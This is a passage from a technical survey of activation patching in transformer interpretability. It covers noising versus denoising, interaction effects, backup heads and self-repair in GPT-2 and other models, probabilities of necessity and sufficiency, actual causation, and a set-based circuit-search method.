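| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the Eiffel Tower example from the first section, the logit difference was +4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt, +2 after denoising and +3 after noising. So $D$ is 6, $N$ is 1 and $I$ is −5. Restoring the component alone recovers most of the 8-point gap between the two prompts, but so does restoring everything except the component.

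Interaction is hard to avoid in a transformer because there is always a route around the component. The residual stream carries earlier information past it, and the other heads in its layer add their own outputs. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that goes around it. If $\Psi(z)$ is the score as a function of the residual stream $z$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

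$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |I| \le \|\delta_M\|\, \|\delta_B\|\, \max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

Here $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply $\Psi$ curves. The four runs put the residual stream at the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. $\bar{H}$ is the average Hessian over this parallelogram, and the maximum is over the same parallelogram.

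The proof compares how the score changes along two opposite sides. $N$ is the change along the side where the rest of the model is clean, and $D$ is the change along the side where it is corrupted. They differ only if the slope in the direction $\delta_M$ changes as we move by $\delta_B$, which is what a second derivative measures. For a one-dimensional example, let $\Psi(z) = z^2$, start at 0 and set $\delta_M = \delta_B = 1$. The four scores are then 4, 1, 1 and 0, so $N$ is 3, $D$ is 1 and $I$ is 2. This matches the formula, because the second derivative of $z^2$ is 2.

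The bound implies that interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and zero when $\Psi$ is an affine function of the stream. Interaction is also zero if the component and its bypass contribute separately to the score. This is often the case in transformers that researchers compile from short programs to test circuit-finding methods, because each program variable has its own part of the residual stream. Of 129 such models, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without having to handle interaction.

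The statistical names for these quantities are inconsistent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in calling the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). But Judea Pearl defined the NIE in 2001 as the quantity they call the PIE. An NIE reported in a paper could therefore be either the noising or the denoising effect.

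### Two rankings of the same heads

Many researchers build circuits by scoring components one at a time and keeping the highest-scoring ones. To see whether the choice between noising and denoising matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average effect under each. A rank correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they are identical, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

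| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Later end year | GPT-2 small | Start year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
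| Later end year | GPT-2 XL | Start year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The agreement is nearly perfect when the prompts differ by one word, as expected from the bound, but it almost disappears for some tasks in the larger models. The two rows for Mary and John in GPT-2 small show that agreement can be close or poor for the same heads and behavior, depending on the corrupted prompt.

With three unrelated names, the differences match the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads. The table gives averages in logits over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets.

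| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
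| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 copies "Mary" to the output, so inserting its clean activation into the corrupted run raises the logit difference more than inserting any other head's. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Noising 9.6, the second most powerful name mover, improves the model's score, so a researcher looking for necessary heads would conclude that 9.6 is harmful.

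Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. It steers the name movers away from "John", and the model does much worse without it. But restoring its output in a prompt about three other people doesn't improve the model's performance, because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

Noising therefore undervalues the four backup heads that behave like name movers, which rank 4–12 under denoising but 15–128 under noising. Denoising undervalues the nine heads that detect the repeated name (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads). Noising places all nine in the top 26, whereas denoising places only 5.5 there.

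The top 26 heads in the noising ranking include 19 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the top 26 in the denoising ranking include 14. Together they include 23. The other three lower the score in both experiments, so they are easy to spot at the bottom of both rankings. Using both experiments would have found the whole circuit, though the two top-26 lists would also have included up to 19 heads from outside it.

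For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. A head's rank may therefore be a poor guide to what it does on a particular sentence.

### When removing more does less damage

Scores for single components also don't add up to the score for a set. For two components, the joint noising effect is

$$N(A, B) = N(A) + N(B) + J(A, B)$$

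where $J$ is the interaction between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this for two early MLP layers in the task about end years. Ablating one lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the other lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The extra 0.216 is $J$, and it is positive because the layers partly duplicate each other.

$J$ has the opposite sign to $I$ because $J$ measures how a component's effect changes when we damage another part of the model, while $I$ measures how it changes when we repair the rest. Damaging either input of an OR gate alone has an effect of 0 and damaging both has an effect of 1, so $J$ is 1 where $I$ was −1. For an AND gate, damaging either input or both has an effect of 1, so $J$ is −1.

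$J$ can separate cases that look the same in the scores for single heads. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive $I$. But once we ablate an S-inhibition head, the induction heads help less, and the negative name movers do less harm. Some, but not all, of the backup heads overlap with the name movers in this way.

For larger sets, the formula needs a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more components:

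$$N(C) = \sum_{M \in C} N(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} J(T)$$

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, one for each group of two or more heads. A ranking of single heads doesn't include these terms, so a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also applied the two-component formula to the whole model, treating the 26-head circuit as one component and the remaining 118 heads as the second. They replaced the heads' outputs with values from the three-name prompts.

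| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads was −2.52. When the circuit is intact, the other heads help the model, and ablating them lowers performance by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises performance by 1.08.

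This makes the removal effect harder to interpret as a measure of necessity. If we count the fall from ablating all the heads as 100%, the circuit has a faithfulness of 61% and a removal effect of 129%. The circuit is clearly necessary as a set, but its removal effect overstates what it contributes in the intact model, because the effect also includes what the other heads do in the circuit's absence.

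### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Statisticians face the same two questions in medicine and law when they ask whether an exposure caused a disease. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) use definitions that Pearl proposed in 1999. Let $X$ be 1 if the cause is present and $Y$ be 1 if the effect occurs, and write $Y_{X=0}$ for the value $Y$ would have if the cause were absent.

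$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{X=0} = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1)$$

$$\text{PS} = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0)$$

$$\text{PNS} = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 \text{ and } Y_{X=0} = 0)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that someone who was neither exposed nor ill would have fallen ill if exposed. PNS is the chance that a person's health depends on the exposure in both ways. The three are related by

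$$\text{PNS} = P(X=1, Y=1)\,\text{PN} + P(X=0, Y=0)\,\text{PS}$$

To apply this to patching, let $X$ be 1 when a component has its clean value. PN is then the share of successful clean runs that noising breaks, and PS is the share of failed corrupted runs that denoising repairs. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts, an input to an AND gate has a PN of 1 and a PS of 0, and an input to an OR gate has a PN of 0 and a PS of 1. PNS is 1/2 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish the gates.

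Tian and Pearl show that PN and PS constrain each other when nothing else influences both the cause and the effect. Under that assumption, both would be 1/2 for either gate. The assumption fails here because the prompt sets $A$ and $B$ together, and $B$ also affects the output. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and it is why noising and denoising can disagree completely.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) adapts the three probabilities to explanations that select part of a model's input, in this case segments of a time series. The definitions carry over to a circuit $C$ and its complement $\bar{C}$:

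$$\text{PNS}(C) = P(C \text{ alone keeps the answer, and } \bar{C} \text{ alone loses it})$$

Suppose a circuit alone keeps the answer on 80 of 100 prompts, and the rest of the network alone loses the answer on 70. The circuit could then be both sufficient and necessary on anywhere from 50 to 70 prompts, so we can't tell from the separate averages how often it is both.

The paper's version of the probability of sufficiency (PS) can be undefined for redundant circuits. It counts only cases in which the complement fails, and in the OR network the complement of $A$ never fails. The PS of $A$ is therefore undefined, even though $A$ is perfectly sufficient by the usual test.

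PN is a probabilistic version of the but-for test and misses the same causes. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give the example of a bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. If she had been a man, the bank would have rejected her for her credit, and if her credit had been good, it would still have rejected her as a woman. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, although her gender was clearly the reason. To identify gender as the cause, they hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, which is a witness in Halpern and Pearl's sense.

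### Can patching show necessity at all?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching establishes only sufficiency. They rely on Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels:

- Association: does $A$ correlate with $B$?
- Intervention: does changing $A$ change $B$, on average over a set of inputs?
- Counterfactual: on this particular input, would changing $A$ have changed $B$?

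Joshi and colleagues place patching on the intervention level and necessity on the higher, counterfactual level. Evidence from one level cannot settle a question on a higher one, so they conclude that patching identifies only a "sufficient (but not necessary) control handle". Yet in the same passage they recommend noising as a test of necessity.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "sufficient". Joshi and colleagues mean that the patch is enough to shift the model's output, not that the component is enough to produce the behavior. If noising a component ends the behavior, the patch was sufficient to end it, so the component was necessary to maintain it.

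Pearl's method for answering questions at the counterfactual level has three steps: we infer the unobserved background conditions from what actually happened, change the cause, and work out the result with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues' main argument is that patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks a structural model of how the variables interact.

This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody can observe all the background conditions or give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. But a neural network is a structural model, and researchers can read all its equations. Urbaniak and colleagues note that in a deterministic model, fixing the background conditions fixes the value of every variable. We can therefore compute every value from the weights and the prompt. If the model picks its words at random, we also have to reuse the same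 random numbers.

For a set of components $S$ and a prompt $x_0$, Joshi and colleagues write the necessity claim as

$$y_{S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \ne y(x_0)$$

which means that the output with $S$ ablated differs from the normal output. To check this, we run the same prompt twice, once with $S$ ablated. Their own example of a counterfactual claim is that the model would have answered "Rome" if one layer's activation had taken the value it has for the Colosseum. A single patching run answers that question exactly. So the claim that patching cannot show necessity is wrong for statements about particular activations on a particular prompt.

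The objection is stronger when researchers report only averages. Suppose a model is right on 60% of prompts normally and on 40% when we ablate a component. The ablation may have turned right answers wrong on 20% of the prompts and changed no others, so the component was necessary for a third of the right answers. Or it may have made every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so the component was necessary for all the right answers. Tian and Pearl's bounds allow any fraction from 1/3 to 1, and we could not narrow that range from a clinical trial with the same averages without further assumptions. With a network, we can find the fraction by comparing the two runs prompt by prompt.

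Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. Some of these claims describe patching results in counterfactual terms, which a prompt-by-prompt comparison could partly justify. That comparison could not justify calling a circuit *the* mechanism for a behavior, because other circuits may also be sufficient. It also could not settle claims about concepts, such as what the model would have said if it had believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, until someone specifies which activations make up that belief.

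When we rerun the network, we also have to choose what else to hold fixed. In the OR network, the output remains if we ablate $A$ alone but disappears if we also hold $B$ off. Both results are certain, and both answer a counterfactual question about $A$. Which test to use depends on what we mean by "necessary."

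## How often do real models contain redundant causes?

The backup heads described so far all come from one behavior in one small model. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller argues that researchers should expect many more cases. One MLP layer has thousands of neurons that act at once, and some of them probably have similar effects on later computation. Engineers can also delete many of a trained model's weights with little loss in performance, which suggests a lot of duplication.

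Mueller gives the example of two neurons that feed a third. Either one alone raises the third neuron's activation almost to its maximum, and both together raise it only slightly further. Ablating either one changes little, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The overlap may also depend on the prompts. A neuron for geographical terms and a neuron for political terms could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries, but not on more varied ones.

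Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, because the main head keeps the backup from having an effect. When a backup compensates fully, ablating the main head changes nothing, so simple ablation can miss both heads. Even ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small did little damage. Mueller is therefore too optimistic in saying that simple ablation would miss only the backup. Preemption is still easier to uncover than overdetermination, as Mueller points out, because researchers can ablate the heads they already know about and see which others start to matter. With overdetermination they may have no known component to start from, so they have to search through combinations.

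Mueller argues that missing even a few components in a large search matters, because the omissions won't be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will keep missing the more redundant kinds, which will skew the resulting account of the model.

Another objection is that neural networks work by degrees, so a redundant component should still show a small effect. Mueller agrees that graded effects make partial causes easier to handle. But researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they can discard two components that each have a small effect even if removing both would end the behavior.

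Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, no one had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their contributions often just add up, so each can be detected by itself.

### Self-repair in a larger model

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had already provided better evidence for preemption. It studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

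"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers are allowed to respond. Ablation can also disrupt the later layers, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

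This happened because later layers compensated. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more than usual. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation of an attention layer that had been raising it. For ablations at middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for backup behavior, although it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

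The two responses have different implications for redundancy. Suppose a component contributes $x$, normally equal to $u$, and a later layer adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. Ablating the component sets $x$ to 0.

| Later layer's response | $f$ normally | $f$ after ablation | $y$ in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | $0$ | $u$ | $u$ |
| Erasure | $-u$ | $0$ | $0$ |

An ablation that does little damage is weak evidence of a redundant cause, because the output can stay the same whether a later layer backs up the ablated component or erases its contribution. A backup is a redundant cause, since the later layer would have produced the output if the component hadn't. With erasure, the later layer was already canceling the component, so the component had no effect on the output for a second cause to duplicate.

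### Repair without a second cause

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same phenomenon in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change in the ablated head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

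If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In several families of models, including Pythia and GPT-2, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair when ablated. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of this repair comes from layer normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream is amplified:

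$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by 0.31 rather than 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. This figure is rough, since they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the repair, which is a different quantity.

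Later heads and MLP layers account for the rest. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often did much of the repair, typically by suppressing the right answer less than before. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

Self-repair is therefore common, but counting the heads that undergo it would overestimate the number of redundant causes. Rescaling or weaker suppression can produce self-repair, and neither means that another component now performs the head's function.

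### Ablating the main heads first

To find the components that do take over, Zhiren Gong and colleagues (2026) remove the known heads and measure which others become more important. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, they define a score for each remaining head $u$, given a set $S$ of main heads:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $S$ is a set of heads rather than a scale, and $z_M$ is the list of logits after ablating the heads in $M$. The score is the effect of ablating $u$ when the heads in $S$ are already ablated, minus the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model. A backup should score high, while a head that is irrelevant or equally important in both situations should score about zero.

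The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the intact model gives token $i$, and $\bar{v}$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount counts as no change, because it doesn't affect the model's predictions.

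Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are undetectable by standard measurements unless $S$ is removed. Their proof uses a model with the logits

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1 - q)\,b\,]\,w$$

where $q$ is 1 if the main heads work and 0 if they are ablated, $b$ is the backup's activation, and $w$ is the contribution that favors the right answer. An irrelevant head $n$ does not appear in the formula. Both $b$ and $n$ are normally 1.

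While $q$ is 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 for every value of $b$, so ablating the backup has no effect and the derivative of the logits with respect to $b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, so a score based on each head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect cannot distinguish the backup from $n$. When $q$ is 0, the expression in brackets equals $b$. Ablating the backup then removes the whole contribution $w$, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

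They tested the score on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as $S$. The table shows how well several methods ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis for ranking the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
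| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect (their score) | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

The score is much better than the standard measurements, though its top eight heads included only four of the known backups. The last two rows show that researchers can also find these backups without ablation, if they compare heads with each other or know what a name mover attends to. The proof does not exclude these methods, because it covers only measurements of each head separately.

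The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth, damage to the behavior and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Rescaling does not explain the result either, since fixing the normalization scale raised the AUC to 0.983.

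They also measured how much each group of heads directly contributed to the logit difference.

| Heads | Name movers working | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 | −0.77 | 0.39 |

Even in the standard example of backup heads, about half of the direct compensation comes from heads outside the backup class. Gong and colleagues emphasize that the backups' contribution tripled, but that was a gain of about 1.1, while the other 133 heads together gained about 1.2. Those heads include the negative name mover 10.7, which starts to promote the right answer once the name movers are gone.

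### Completing the circuit, and eight other models

Gong and colleagues next used the score to repair an incomplete circuit. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how far each one's score fell. This is Wang and colleagues' completeness test for a single choice of $K$.

The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. Choosing eight heads by their ablation effect after the name movers were removed reduced it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a known backup. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the researchers found the right heads.

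The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Gong and colleagues measured repair directly in 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, covering four types of head. They ablated a main set of heads, held each remaining head at its normal output so that it could not compensate, and recorded any further loss. The score correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the tests, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

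They also tried eight other models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Nobody has labeled the backups in these models, so they ablated the four strongest induction heads together with the ten highest-scoring other heads and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. In all eight models, the damage was greater than with ten random heads, and on average it was 6.7 times as great. But choosing the ten heads by a gradient-based score computed in the intact model worked about as well, with average damage 6.9 times as great as with random heads. Such a score can't detect a fully dormant head, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether these models contain any.

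### Do the individual backups take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference fell when they ablated each backup head, first with the three name movers intact and then with all three ablated. The descriptions in the table come from Wang and colleagues.

| Head | Behavior | Name movers working | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
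| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | Lowers "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 11.2 | Favors "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. The heads whose effect increases most when the name movers aren't working are 11.2 and 10.2, which behave differently from name movers.

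This seems hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.941 for the same eight heads. The difference may come from the ablation method, since Gong and colleagues used zeros and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Gong and colleagues also tried average, resampled and random values, and the AUC stayed between 0.961 and 0.974. But they took the resampled values from sentences like the original, in which one name occurs twice, so they did not test the three-name replacement.

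Their measurements of the logit difference suggest that the ablation method is not the main reason. With zero ablation, removing a backup lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.046 when the name movers were working and 0.102 when they were not. The table above gives averages of 0.056 and 0.189. With both methods, removing a backup has a larger average effect once the name movers are gone. These averages are misleading, though, because head 11.2 accounts for more than half of the increase in the table.

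A more likely reason is that the two groups measured different things. The co-ablation score counts any change in the model's predictions, whereas the logit difference measures only the choice between the two names. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect measured by $\mathcal{E}$ lies in the difference between the names. A head that raises both names equally could therefore get a high score without helping the model choose "Mary".

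Wang and colleagues selected the eight backups by a third measure, their direct effect after the name movers were ablated. A head's direct effect can grow without its removal harming performance any more than before, if other heads would compensate for its loss. Settling the matter would require applying all three measures to each head with the same replacement values.

### Has anyone found true overdetermination?

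Some newer results bear on Mueller's concession. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and backups one at a time reduced the logit difference by a total of 0.67, while ablating all 11 heads together reduced it by 1.30. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, found a similar overlap between early MLP layers in the task about end years. MLP 2 partly duplicates MLP 1 and MLP 3, whether they ablate with averages or resampled values.

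When ablating two components together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone, the cause could be either preemption or overdetermination. We can tell them apart by ablating one component while holding the other at its normal output. If the behavior survives, the other component's normal output was already enough, as in overdetermination. If the behavior fails, the other component had to change its output to compensate, as in preemption.

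Gong and colleagues ran this test on the backups. They ablated the name movers and then held the eight backups at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups therefore do compensate for the ablated name movers, so this is at least partly preemption.

Joint ablation alone cannot show which kind of redundancy the MLP layers have. Ablating MLP 1 or MLP 2 by itself noticeably lowers the score, so single ablations detect both. These results establish partial overlap, but not the case that Mueller said was missing, in which several active components are each sufficient and a search over single components would miss them all.

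### Does a dormant backup belong in the explanation?

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact model or the one that compensates after an ablation. They suggested that Halpern's work on actual causation might help answer this.

That work supports leaving the backup out. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that lists every actual cause of an event in a causal model. For the broken bottle, it lists Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit but nothing Billy did. Likewise, in Gong and colleagues' equation, the backup's activation makes no difference to the output while the main heads are working.

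Including backups would also make it hard to know where to stop, because whether a component is a backup depends on which other components are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the induction heads instead of the name movers, their score ranked the eight known backups below chance, with an AUC of 0.36. An explanation that covered every possible removal might have to include much of the network. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a model into states that no input would produce. Some of the repair may just be a side effect of those states.

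However, a circuit that leaves out the backup heads wrongly predicts what happens when someone ablates the main heads. A developer who removed the main heads to get rid of an unwanted behavior might find that it persists. Gong and colleagues conclude that an explanation should describe "how causal responsibility reorganizes" when the circuit is disrupted.

The label "backup" may also reflect the choice of prompts. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text even when the model is intact. They suggest that heads in several layers can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If so, a more varied set of prompts would show that the backups are regular parts of a name-copying circuit.

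As in the two-component backup network, researchers can omit a truly dormant component when explaining what the intact model did, but not when explaining what happens after an ablation.

However, GPT-2's backup heads are active even in the intact model, where they directly contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, almost a quarter as much as the name movers. *Slaying the Hydra* reports a similar result from noising these heads while holding some later heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads can't compensate. Holding the later heads fixed raises the name movers' effect from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowers the backups' effect only from 0.74 to 0.60. There is therefore a case for including the backups, as a group, in the circuit because of what they already do, whether or not an explanation should also cover what they would do if the name movers failed.

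## Can definitions of actual causation identify a circuit's parts?

To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, philosophers imagine holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. Interpretability researchers can actually do this in a neural network, because they can set any component to any value. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Sankaran Vaidyanathan, Rafal Urbaniak and colleagues turn this idea into a method for finding circuits.

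### Holding the backups still

Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ a set of components. Ordinary noising gives the components in $M$ their corrupted values and lets everything downstream respond. The new version also chooses a witness set $W$ from the downstream components and pins it at its clean values, so that it cannot compensate. With $Y$ for the logit difference, the effect is

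$$N(M; W) = Y(x) - Y\big(x;\; M \leftarrow M(x'),\; W \leftarrow W(x)\big)$$

In the backup network, where $B$ switches on only if $A$ fails, noising $A$ alone has no effect on the output because $B$ takes over. If we also pin $B$ at 0, its value on the clean prompt, the output falls from 1 to 0. Noising $B$ has no effect, whether or not we pin $A$ at its clean value. The measure therefore matches the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, under which $A$ is a cause and $B$ is not.

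Pinning does not help with overdetermination. In the OR network, $B$ is not downstream of $A$, and holding it at its clean value of 1 would keep the output on anyway. We have to noise both components together to see any effect. The method therefore averages over many choices of $M$ as well as $W$:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{M,W}\,[\,N(M; W)\,]$$

This departs from Halpern and Pearl, who ask only whether at least one suitable witness exists. The score also has no minimality condition.

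Pinning later heads in this way raised the name movers' effect in GPT-2 small from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' from 0.74 to 0.60, so the name movers' effect became the larger of the two. Compensation by later heads had hidden about seven-eighths of the name movers' effect.

Only heads in layers after the ablated head can compensate in this way. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, and no name mover is in an earlier layer, so ablating the name movers cannot change these two heads' outputs. They are closer to overdetermining causes than to preempted ones, and pinning them would have no effect.

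Pinning also cannot distinguish a later layer that backs up a component from one that erases its contribution. If we remove the component and pin the later layer, the output drops by the component's full contribution in both cases. A head can therefore get full credit for a contribution that never reached the output.

### Searching over sets of heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore $2^{144}$ possible sets of them, far too many to test. The search algorithm in *Slaying the Hydra*, called JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth testing:

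1. Give every head an inclusion score, starting at 0.
2. Draw several sets of $k$ heads by adding random noise to the inclusion scores and keeping the $k$ highest.
3. For each set, pin a chosen share of the downstream heads (none, half or all) and measure the effect of noising the set on a batch of prompt pairs.
4. Use the gradient of the effect to adjust the inclusion scores, so that damaging sets become more likely.
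5. Repeat with smaller and smaller $k$. The default sizes for GPT-2 small are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during the whole run, limiting how much any one step can contribute. The top $\ell$ heads form the circuit of size $\ell$.

A large set can contain both a head and its backup, so it can reveal an effect that neither has alone. Smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that were only in the same set.

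Training time depends on the number of steps and sets, not on the number of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising each head separately. On the two smaller models in the study, training was two to eight times slower than noising each head.

### Kill, net and early recognition

The paper measures necessity with "kill", a removal effect rescaled so that 1 is the effect of noising every candidate head:

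$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{m(\text{intact}) - m(C \text{ noised})}{m(\text{intact}) - m(\text{all heads noised})}$$

A circuit can score well on kill simply because it contains heads that the model needs for almost everything. The researchers therefore also noise the same circuit while the model performs other tasks, and subtract the average damage there:

$$\text{Net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{Kill}(C)\} - \operatorname*{average}_{\text{other tasks } j}\, \max\{0, \text{Kill}_j(C)\}$$

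If removing a circuit scores 0.9 on its own task and averages 0.6 on the others, its net score is only 0.3. Faithfulness, the removal effect and minimality don't detect damage to other tasks, because each measures one behavior at a time. EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates noising effects from gradients, matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, but its net score was negative on three of them.

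To compare whole rankings, the paper averages each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 head to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. It calls the result the circuit recognition score. Values above 1 count as 1. The score favors rankings that put the important heads first. The standard benchmark scores weight all circuit sizes equally and can lead to the opposite conclusion about which ranking is better.

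### Fifteen comparisons

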